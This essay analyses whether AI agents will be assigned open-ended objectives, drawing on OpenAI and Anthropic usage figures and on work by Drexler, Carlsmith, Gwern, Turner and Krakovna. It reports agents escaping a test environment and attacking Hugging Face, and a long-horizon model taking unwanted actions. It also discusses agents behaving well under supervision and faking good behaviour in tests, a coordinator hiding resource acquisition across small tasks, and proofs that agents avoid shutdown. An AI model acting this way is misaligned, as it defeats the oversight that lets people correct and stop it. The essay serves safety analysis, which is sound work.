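2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware.
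5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output under these headings and measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of activity had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. One team stopped holding the sessions where researchers came for help with their experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

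Token counts understate planning because a decision takes fewer words than the work that follows. An agent could choose a month's research in 200 tokens and then write 200,000 tokens of code. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figures the same way: people decide what needs doing, and agents take on bounded pieces of it.

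Agents may be starting to help direct research. In interviews for the November study, OpenAI's researchers said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They criticised the agents' research judgment, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. An agent that suggests ideas has more influence than one that only writes code, but a researcher who chooses among its suggestions still sets the task.

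Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research AI performs. IT之家 describes a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude leads the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

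To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the estimate of how much work Claude does relies on Claude's own judgment. The index weights tasks by human working time and does not measure how often Claude succeeds, so its 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

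A high-level prompt leaves more of the method to the agent, but the task can still have a clear end. In an Anthropic example described by The Rundown AI, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have given only a broad instruction, but the task is complete once the pipeline works.

### Beyond software and AI companies

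Agent use outside software development is growing quickly from a small base. From August 2025 to early June 2026, the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold, and the number in organisations grew 189-fold. Codex now accounts for more than 85% of the output tokens used by lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI. But more than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was still engineering or coding.

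Anthropic's February study examined about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those actions. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce were among the other uses, but none made up more than a few percent. Anthropic suggests that fields such as law and medicine may take longer to adopt agents because their work is harder to check than software.

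Research by people outside the AI companies is scarcer and older. Anthropic cites two studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and found that the agents in regular use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Yang and colleagues studied how people use products from Perplexity, an AI search company, and found mostly productivity and learning tasks. Agents have improved so much since then that neither finding can be relied on to describe late 2026.

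Some jobs in Anthropic's sample do look ongoing. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. The most autonomous groups included checking whether a computer system is healthy (8.0 for autonomy, 1.1 for risk), trading cryptocurrency for profit (7.7 and 2.2), and watching an inbox for urgent messages (7.5 and 1.7).

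The trading agents matter most for the forecast. An agent that watches an inbox needs few resources beyond access to it, and more money would not help it notice an urgent message. A trading agent can nearly always use more money, and it can reinvest its profits. If nobody gives it an end date, it has the kind of standing objective that gathering resources helps most.

It is not known how common such assignments are. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. It also saw each action separately and could not reliably link it to the agent's other actions, so a single cryptocurrency purchase would look the same whether the agent had been told to stop on Friday or to keep making money for as long as it could.

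## What developers say they are building

Developers' plans are evidence of what people will be able to assign to agents next. OpenAI's are the easiest to examine because the company has set dated targets for automating its own research. It promises agents that can take on longer tasks, run for longer and need less supervision. Some of its aims could also lead to objectives with no end point, although OpenAI says people will set the goals.

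### The research intern and the automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman gave the 2028 target in reply to a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, after complaining that the term had become "hugely overloaded".

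On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The few days are the researcher's time, and the definition includes no running time for the system. The term "well-defined" suggests that the tasks are bounded.

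In a spring interview published by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki had said that the two systems differ in how long they can work autonomously and how specific their instructions must be. An intern might test a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. He did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if someone simply told it to improve model capability or to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

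These examples differ in whether they have a clear end, as well as in length. Running an evaluation ends with a result, but a model can always be improved further, so "improve model capability" is open-ended, and without a deadline it is a standing objective. Researchers have no agreed test for when alignment is solved, although solving it sounds like a task with an end. If the 2028 system can act on instructions like these, it will be able to take on open-ended tasks as well as longer ones.

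Pachocki also suggested why the two abilities might develop together. A mathematical problem that takes a year can have a clear criterion of success, but deciding what to do on the first day is very open-ended. The agent has to judge its partial progress long before there is a proof to check. Training agents on year-long bounded tasks could therefore make them better at vague ones too, although the proof itself would still be a bounded task.

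### How the 2028 goal has changed

Descriptions of OpenAI's automated researcher have varied. In October 2025, Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* described a fully autonomous system that could conduct large scientific projects. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a group of agents that would tackle problems too large or complex for people, in fields from mathematics and biology to business and policy.

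In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. The September announcement again promised an automated AI researcher, but one that works under human supervision.

The June version would be much easier to achieve, because "a significant fraction" might not require much. Agents were already doing about three quarters of OpenAI's research by August, measured by running time alone.

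*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which would be a much bigger change. OpenAI did not go that far in its September announcement. The company could meet its June description, and perhaps its September one, with agents that do only bounded tasks.

### Which aims imply an objective without an end

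Pachocki told Heaven that OpenAI was close to having models "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do". This claim is about running time, and an agent that never stops could have a standing objective or work through a queue of separate bounded tasks, as a plumber does over a career.

Another of Pachocki's predictions comes closer to a standing objective. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki thinks data centres could eventually take over the work of entire corporations such as OpenAI or Google, leaving a handful of people in place of a huge organisation. Most corporations have no planned end date, and a handful of people could not make all of a corporation's decisions. They could still keep responsibility for the long-term objective and give the agents quarterly targets. Pachocki worried that so few people would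 hold "extremely concentrated power", which is a different problem from agents seeking power for themselves.

OpenAI is also directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the reason that OpenAI sees no other way to remain at the frontier of AI research. Self-improvement has no natural end, since each model can help build a better one.

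Even so, no single agent needs to have self-improvement as its objective. OpenAI could give one agent an experiment to run and another a bug to fix, while its staff decide what to try next. Each agent would then have a bounded task, and the standing objective would be the company's. An agent would have that objective itself if it spent years choosing experiments by how much they would improve later models.

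Altman and Pachocki's June plan includes "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, to use however they choose. The user would set the objective horizon, and might ask for a recipe or for help managing their savings until they retire.

| OpenAI's aim or prediction | What it promises | Does the objective lack an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Tasks that take a person up to a few days | No, the tasks are well defined |
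| Automated AI researcher | Longer autonomous work from less specific instructions | It could, if the instruction is simply to improve models |
| Models that work indefinitely | Unlimited running time | Only if one objective covers all the work |
| A corporation's work done in a data centre | A few people in place of a large organisation | Probably, unless people divide the work into bounded tasks |
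| Personal AGI | Help with whatever the user wants | It depends on the user |

The ambitions Heaven attributes to OpenAI's rivals are harder to classify this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company is building the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center". Demis Hassabis told Heaven in 2022 that DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, was founded to solve the world's hardest problems. Both statements describe what AI might achieve, not the tasks people would give it. Amodei's "country of geniuses", for example, could work on a million separate problems, each with a clear end.

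Anthropic's scale for AI's role in its own research is more specific, but it measures how much people take part in a task, so a task could be rated fully autonomous and still take less than an hour.

Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection with OpenAI, told Heaven that many people are excited about systems for longer-running scientific research, largely because coding agents have been so successful.

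### The limits OpenAI states

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide when to scale up or pause. Udinmwen reports that in November the company still described humans as "central to AI development". Altman and Pachocki reject automating everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect that deciding what is worth doing will be a key role for people in the long term.

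Not all of these statements are commitments. The statement about research priorities describes how OpenAI works now, while Altman and Pachocki describe the future they want. Pachocki lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among OpenAI's priorities, which implies that the company has not yet worked out how.

People can also stay in charge of an agent's goals and still set long-term ones. For example, an owner who tells an agent to keep a shop profitable has set a goal with no end date. A rule that every assignment expires unless a person renews it would directly limit the objective horizon, but none of these statements includes one.

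OpenAI is more explicit about safety. It says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems, and that it will slow or stop development of any system it cannot adequately safeguard. In the summer of 2026, a group of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it tightened security and monitoring.

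In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI was thus willing to delay work on its most capable model, but the allocation to training and experiments on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decrease.

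Pachocki thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. In the same essay, he calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds these positions somewhat contradictory. They are compatible if OpenAI would rather slow down with its competitors than alone, but then its restraint depends partly on what they do. However, Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

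### How much the aims predict

Two of OpenAI's October 2025 forecasts can already be checked. Altman said that AI might make small new discoveries by 2026 and big ones by 2028, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He also warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" to build its automated researchers on time.

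The forecast about discoveries was too cautious by more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question, open for roughly 90 years, about the equations that describe how fluids move.

OpenAI says it built its research intern on time, but this is hard to assess because its definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help people may give it. If the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October results also holds for longer tasks, its agents working without help would complete about 17% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. The definition allows human direction, which should raise that figure.

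Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. Brown has an interest in the company's success, but the claim is plausible even if the model often fails. If the model takes ten minutes to attempt a job that would occupy an intern for a day, a researcher has time to check the result and try again.

This record is a reason to take the 2028 target seriously, though it consists of only two forecasts from one company. Both were about what AI would be able to do. The forecast about open-ended assignments depends on what people will ask AI to do, and the record doesn't show whether OpenAI can predict that.

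Developers' aims can also influence the future by directing money and effort. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but that it prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research. This choice is better evidence of commitment than a statement on a livestream, because it means giving up progress in mathematics.

OpenAI's stated aims should be most informative about the tasks agents are given in AI research, because OpenAI will both develop and use the automated researcher. If it builds a system that can act on "improve model capability", its own staff can give that instruction. In other fields, customers choose the tasks, and they may give a system that can run for months a question that takes ten minutes.

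OpenAI also has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. Storyboard18 notes that the company announced its targets as it became a public benefit corporation, which gave it more freedom to raise capital. Investors have more reason to pay for computing power if they expect it to run an automated researcher. Friar argues that more capable models expand the range of work customers can afford to do, and that OpenAI's pricing lets customers spend more as they get more value.

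Developers also have a commercial reason to be reassuring. A business is more likely to buy agents if it expects to stay in control of them, and governments may see less need to regulate a company that promises restraint. OpenAI's admission that it cannot yet reach full self-improvement safely is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for the company. But the admission could still help OpenAI, because it supports Pachocki's case for mandatory safety standards, which would also bind competitors.

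Developers have a commercial interest in selling more work, but the work need not be open-ended. Friar writes that "the completed task" is what matters to customers, and a company that sells completed tasks can grow by selling longer tasks or more of them. It could also earn money for years from an agent that manages a customer's business indefinitely.

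## Reasons to assign open-ended goals and reasons to keep tasks bounded

A company that sells agents can profit from both bounded and open-ended work, so the choice between them depends largely on which its customers find more useful. Competition gives customers good reasons to stop approving each step an agent takes. The reasons to give a task no end date are weaker and apply mostly to goals such as profit, which are easy to measure and never finished.

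### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running several agents at once on bug fixes, new features, a website and marketing. The agents could not see each other's work, so Groth had to copy bug reports between conversations and remember which agent was changing which part of the code. Groth's attention limited how much got done. From late August 2026, Groth gave each project an orchestrator, an agent that creates and coordinates the others but builds nothing itself. In two weeks, the agents made more commits (saved changes to the code) to one app than Groth had in five years, though the number of commits is a poor measure of value.

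*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, explains why waiting for a person to decide becomes a worse bottleneck as AI improves. A "tool AI" only provides information, as a route planner does, and a person decides what to do with it. An "agent AI" acts on its own conclusions. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process can gain from speeding up one part. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

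Suppose an agent needs 50 minutes for a piece of work and a person needs 10 minutes to check it. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5, less than a sixfold speedup. Without the check, the work would take 30 seconds. Adding more agents doesn't help beyond 48 pieces a day, because that is all one person can check in eight hours.

Human checks can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, they once gained a lot by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

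An agent that follows steps written in advance has to wait for new instructions when something unexpected happens. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that planning is especially useful in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. For example, someone launching a product can't list the right responses to a rival's price cut before it happens, but an agent that chooses its own subgoals can respond the same day. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan for this reason, but warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI system will need for a task.

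Gwern makes the stronger claim that an agent can always match or beat a tool, because an agent can choose to only give advice. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

### Why an end date costs less than an approval

These arguments favour agents that work without interruption. They give much less reason to extend the objective horizon, since an agent can choose all its own steps for a week and then stop.

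Approving each of an agent's actions takes far more time than periodically deciding whether to renew its assignment. As a rough example, if an agent takes 200 actions a day and its owner spends 30 seconds approving each one, approvals take 100 minutes a day. If the owner instead drops the approvals and spends two hours a month on the renewal decision, that averages about six minutes per working day. Competition therefore creates strong pressure to drop the approvals but only weak pressure to drop the end date.

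Carlsmith gives a more direct reason for long objectives, which is that people and institutions have long-term aims of their own, such as running a factory or achieving a political outcome, and will probably want to automate the pursuit of them. A monthly target can be a bad substitute. An agent told to maximise a shop's cash by the end of the month might sell off the stock and skip repairs. The owner could prevent this by also scoring the condition in which the agent leaves the shop, but that would make the shop's future part of the objective again.

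In the mathematics behind the power-seeking theorems, such a score can make a short assignment equivalent to an endless one. Suppose the agent works for T steps, and its score is the discounted reward it collects plus γᵀV(s), where s is the final state of the shop and V(s) is the highest reward obtainable from that state onwards, discounted at the same rate. The plan with the highest score is then the first T steps of the best plan for the endless objective. If a detour to gather resources is worthwhile under the endless objective, it is also worthwhile under the monthly one, because V includes the later reward those resources make possible.

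If V assumes that any competent manager could take over, the agent gains nothing by still being in charge next month. Monthly assignments scored this way still remove the agent's reason to stay in operation, but not its reason to gather resources for the shop.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI systems could do everything people want through services that are each limited in scope and duration. Self-preservation and resource acquisition help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. On this view, pursuing long-term subgoals wastes resources on a bounded task, so competition to offer cheap and fast services gives developers a reason to suppress such behaviour, including power-seeking.

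Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are or can be bounded, because people want them finished without undue cost or delay. This includes managing other work. Asking users what they want, choosing a system to provide it, monitoring its quality and upgrading it can all be separate, bounded tasks.

A bounded task needs a budget as well as a deadline, because more resources can help an agent achieve even a narrow goal, as in Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot. The budget also has to include what the agent earns, since an agent that starts with $1,000 and can reinvest its sales revenue may come to control far more.

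Drexler expects competition to give AI systems control of fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not of strategy. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one on instinct. A strategy can also authorise quick responses in advance, as American nuclear strategy does.

Chess is an awkward precedent for having people choose from a list of good options, because human players did this until their choices began to make the results worse. But a human choice adds much less when everyone agrees on what counts as success, as they do in chess. A hospital board choosing between shorter waiting times and a new cancer ward is partly deciding what it wants, and Drexler regards finding out what people want as part of the work.

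Profit is such a measure for many owners. It is also a goal with no end point, and having money helps in pursuing it. The goals that most reward gathering resources may therefore be the ones where people have least reason to stay involved in decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will be made up entirely of agents, in areas where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

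### Review points and liability

Buyers also have trouble judging open-ended work. A company that asks an agent to improve its reputation may wait two years for an effect and then be unable to tell whether the agent or an advertising campaign caused it. Regular reviews make this easier, because the company can check the results every three months, for example, and keep funding the work only if they were useful.

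But a milestone can be a bad measure of what the buyer wants. In Carlsmith's example, railway builders who are paid for each mile of track have a reason to lay track that nobody needs. If every available milestone has this problem, the buyer may do better to state the long-term goal and accept that progress will be hard to judge.

Legal liability gives owners another reason to limit what they hand over to agents. Suppose giving an agent open-ended control of a warehouse would earn a company an extra $10,000 a year but carry a 1% annual risk of an accident that does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, so a company that must pay in full should refuse. If the company has only $500,000 in assets, bankruptcy limits its expected loss to $5,000 a year, and it would gain by accepting. Liability therefore restrains rich companies better than poor ones, unless the law requires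 insurance.

Liability also has little effect if a court cannot establish which agent did what. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that society needs ways to monitor and trace agents before it can build consistent liability rules, partly because agents will soon be able to take on long-term goals. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop people from adopting agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

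### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast, who interviewed Michael Cohen about the article, it defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the ones it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The goal could be an ordinary one; the blog Judgment Misguided (2024) quotes the article's example of training an agent to maximise profit on an online retail platform.

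Cohen and colleagues prefer a ban to a safety test because they think a test is unlikely to reveal the danger. A tester cannot safely give a very capable agent a real chance to escape human control. If the chance is fake and the agent can tell, it has a reason to behave well until its release.

Cohen accepts that the ban would also block some harmless agents, because nobody knows where the line between harmless and dangerous agents falls. The ban could start from the amount of computing used in training, which Cohen calls a crude measure, and exempt systems that purely imitate people. Cohen has also designed an agent that pursues only reward it receives inside a sealed room, but concedes that the isolation would be inconvenient for some uses.

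*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators could observe actions more easily than objectives, but the length of a sequence reflects an agent's running time more than its objective horizon. A rule based on sequence length could therefore be stricter for the agent that watches a website than for the one that chooses trees.

A ban on long-term planners also might not cover teams of short-term ones. A developer could connect a thousand agents that each plan only a day ahead.

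### Dividing the development of a drug

Drexler uses biomedical research to argue that nobody needs to give a broad, long project to a single agent. A company developing a treatment for a disease might expect to spend ten years finding a promising compound, testing it in animals, running trials in people, winning approval and setting up manufacturing. This work already divides into experiments, modelling, budgeting and project management, and the law typically requires human oversight of the riskiest parts.

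The company might create 5,000 assignments, few of them longer than a week. For example, one agent might have until Thursday and a $500 computing budget to find a way to make a compound with a yield above 60%. Nothing that happens after Thursday affects whether the agent succeeds, so its assignment gives it no reason to buy a laboratory or to resist being switched off on Friday.

But a person or an AI system still has to compare plans by their effects years ahead. After a weak trial result, for example, the company must choose between running a larger trial, changing the dose and abandoning the compound. The person or AI system that compares these options is the one pursuing the long-term goal.

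If a research director makes the decisions, the agents working under that person no longer meet the long-horizon condition. The company still has a long-term goal and may seek money and influence, as drug companies did before AI. Groth fills the director's role for software, deciding what to do with the finished changes the agents bring.

But a director who approves 200 recommendations a day without time to understand them has in effect handed the decisions to the system that writes the recommendations. Gwern sees signs of this in the US drone programme, where operational pressure seemed to be leading human overseers to approve decisions without scrutiny.

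### When a coordinating agent holds the objective

The company could instead tell a coordinating agent to get the drug approved and let it write the workers' assignments. The coordinator's task would then last as long as the project, even though each worker's task would still be short.

Suppose two years of work remain, and an automated laboratory would take 100 days to acquire and then double the pace. By the earlier formula, the detour saves time if more than 200 days of work remain, so the coordinator should take it. It can ask one agent to find a site by Tuesday and another to negotiate a loan by Friday. Neither agent needs a laboratory for its own bounded task, yet together they carry out a plan to gain resources. Someone who inspected the assignments one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

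Several large agent teams now have a coordinating level. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a team built by the coding company Cursor, in which planner agents split up a goal and leave all the coding to worker agents, which never plan. The team rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. One version passed 80% of a hidden test set after four hours. Lin thinks single agents drift on long tasks because they have to track both the overall goal and the details. Dividing the work also saves money, because the workers can run on cheaper models.

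Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Anthropic used a much larger team, of 1,000 agents, to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier version, and told one lead agent to divide the work among the other 999. For the earlier version, a researcher had directed dozens of agents for 11 days. This time nobody directed the agents this way, so the lead agent did much of the coordinating that a person had done before.

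The lead's objective was still bounded. An automatic grader checked each proof, the team had limited time, and none of the agents had internet access. A coordinating agent has a long objective only if people give it one, regardless of the team's size.

Ordinary users can now get a similar structure. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Code Projects, in which one long-running conversation breaks a goal into separate threads, reviews the results and keeps track of deadlines and decisions. The threads keep running after the user closes the laptop. Someone could use it to finish one feature by Friday or to look after a product for years.

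### When no single agent holds it

A group of systems can also pursue a long-term objective that none of its members has. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and the second generates plans that the first rates highly. The third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth breaks the plan into tasks. None of them needs to be trying to maximise earnings, but together they plan toward that goal.

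*Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, an existing system that keeps part of a project's direction outside any one agent. Agents can read and edit the specification in a shared space. A long-running agent can brief a replacement and retire. Models often stop early because they wrongly conclude that they have finished, so Intent prompts them when completed tasks make new ones possible. In the Fermat experiment, too, software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

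Keeping the goal in a shared file makes short-lived agents less reassuring than they might seem. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to preserve itself because it has to exist later to promote its goal later. With a shared file, any agent can carry on with the goal, so switching one off doesn't stop the project. People can still edit the file or shut down the whole system, unless the system selects plans that prevent them from doing so.

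Drexler warns against treating every collection of services as an agent. An economy tends to accumulate resources and improve its technology, but these tendencies come from many local incentives rather than an overall plan. This fairly describes 50 independent firms that each sell a service to the drug company. It fits Carlsmith's four systems poorly, because designers built them to choose plans by predicted long-term earnings. A ban on long-term planning agents would have to cover combinations like Carlsmith's, or developers could avoid it by splitting a planner into parts.

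### When dividing the work shortens the horizon

The wording of the short assignments also matters. If the company asks the chemistry agent for whichever method most improves the drug's chance of approval, results years away count toward the agent's objective, even though it stops work on Thursday. Asking for a method that meets a required yield and a maximum cost would exclude those results. Training could undo some of this separation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expects teams of agents to be trained to cooperate rather than depend mainly on elaborate prompts. If developers reward every member for the team's final result, the workers may learn to work toward more than their own assignments.

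A drug project ends in approval or failure, but maintaining a large program has no set end because new faults and requests keep arriving. If agents only repair what users report, each repair is a bounded task and no agent needs an objective beyond it. If a coordinating agent has to keep the program secure and popular indefinitely, it has a standing objective, and it may find that more servers or control of a rival program would help it meet that objective.

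Companies are unlikely to divide work among agents just to shorten horizons, because doing so is expensive. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Dividing work can also make the results worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource, such as the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget.

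Cost and performance therefore favour making one person or agent responsible for the whole goal. A person could still fill that role at little expense, since two hours a month is enough to approve or reject a coordinator's plan. Understanding the plan well enough to choose a different one may take much longer.

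## Whether a trained system pursues the horizon it is assigned

A company can tell a coordinating agent to get a drug approved, but this leads to a two-year plan only if the agent's model acts on the instruction. The model learned how to respond to instructions in training, where most tasks were probably much shorter. In theory, its horizon could be shorter or longer than the one people assign. Recent models mostly stick to a stated goal through long simulated runs, but these experiments do not show how far ahead the models plan.

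### Instruction, reward and learned goal

Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated shops. Each run lasts 30 days, and the reward is the bank balance at the end. An owner then tells the model to keep a real shop profitable, with no end date.

The instruction has an indefinite horizon, but the training reward depended on nothing after day 30. The model might have learned to pursue whatever horizon its instructions state, to raise the balance by day 30, or to hold as much money as possible at all times. Any of these could have scored well in training, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one the model learned. It would help to vary the length of the runs, with some lasting 10 days and others 300, and to always state the length in the instructions. A model that ignored the stated length would then score worse.

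### Horizons that carry over from training

An agent trained on 30-day runs may treat a year as twelve separate months. In the Vending-Bench example, the ten-day search for better suppliers would raise earnings by about 7% over a year but lose money within a single month. An agent that plans one month at a time would never do this search, even if the owner clearly explained that the shop should last. It would also have little reason to gather power. But the owner would earn less, which gives developers a reason to train agents on longer runs.

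The opposite error is to carry a long horizon into a small task. In year-long runs, an agent may learn to save money, keep accounts open and hold on to every permission, because these habits usually become useful before the run ends. When someone asks it to fix one bug, it might keep its access to the code afterwards. A single repair would not show whether this is a leftover habit or the agent is pursuing something beyond the bug.

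*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason why testing might miss an agent with a broad goal of its own. The agent would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else, and the reward it earned this way would reinforce the goal. It would seek power more directly once it noticed that training had ended. The argument is about future systems with very general abilities that already have such a goal, so it doesn't show that long training tasks would create one.

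OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use, and explains that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take them. An over-persistent agent does not necessarily have a long objective horizon, since it can try too hard to finish its current task without pursuing any outcome beyond it.

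### Why reward may not become the goal

The theorems about power describe agents that maximise reward, but Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally won't maximise it. The argument concerns methods that directly adjust a network's behaviour after each attempt, without having it search through possible futures.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot drops litter into a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as spotting litter and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does. But training has never strengthened any processing aimed at the button, so the robot has no particular reason to press it.

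Training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't specifically favour agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when litter lands in the bin, wanting litter in bins works as well as wanting reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people mainly pursue other things. Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the most reward, but the proofs need conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every possible action, which would soon destroy a robot.

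If Turner is right, an agent need not adopt the discount factor γ used to train it. In training, γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. A robot trained with a low γ need not value a clean room less because it becomes clean later. Its horizon depends on what it learned to care about, which γ doesn't determine.

Turner's argument has two limits. The robot starts with no processing aimed at reward, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepted in 2025 that training might well reinforce thoughts about reward, so whether it does is a question for experiments. The argument also covers only some designs. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that agents like AlphaGo, which search through possible moves, do maximise reward directly. If a shop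 agent simulated a year of trading and picked the plan with the highest profit, its horizon would be the one its designers had set for the search.

The argument also doesn't rule out power-seeking. A robot whose goal is clean rooms might still seek control of the button to prevent anyone from training it to pursue a different goal.

### When trained agents would still avoid shutdown

According to Tarsney, one limitation of the existing power-seeking theorems is that they assume agents maximise discounted reward, or that training has pushed them to do so. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes this assumption. It requires only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If there are more ways to redirect it towards keeping its options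 open than towards closing them off, most settings produce an agent that keeps its options open.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply this result to agents that learn a goal in training, whether or not that goal is the training reward. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

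Now suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice.
2. If the agent is patient enough, shutdown must have a higher reward under this goal than any state the agent could keep revisiting. Otherwise it would do better to carry on.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. Carrying on is now better, because the agent can collect the higher reward again and again.
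4. The swap changes rewards only for states that never came up in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well.

Each state that the agent can keep revisiting allows a different swap. With nine such states, for every goal that leads the agent to shut down, at least nine lead it to carry on, so it avoids shutdown under at least 90% of goals.

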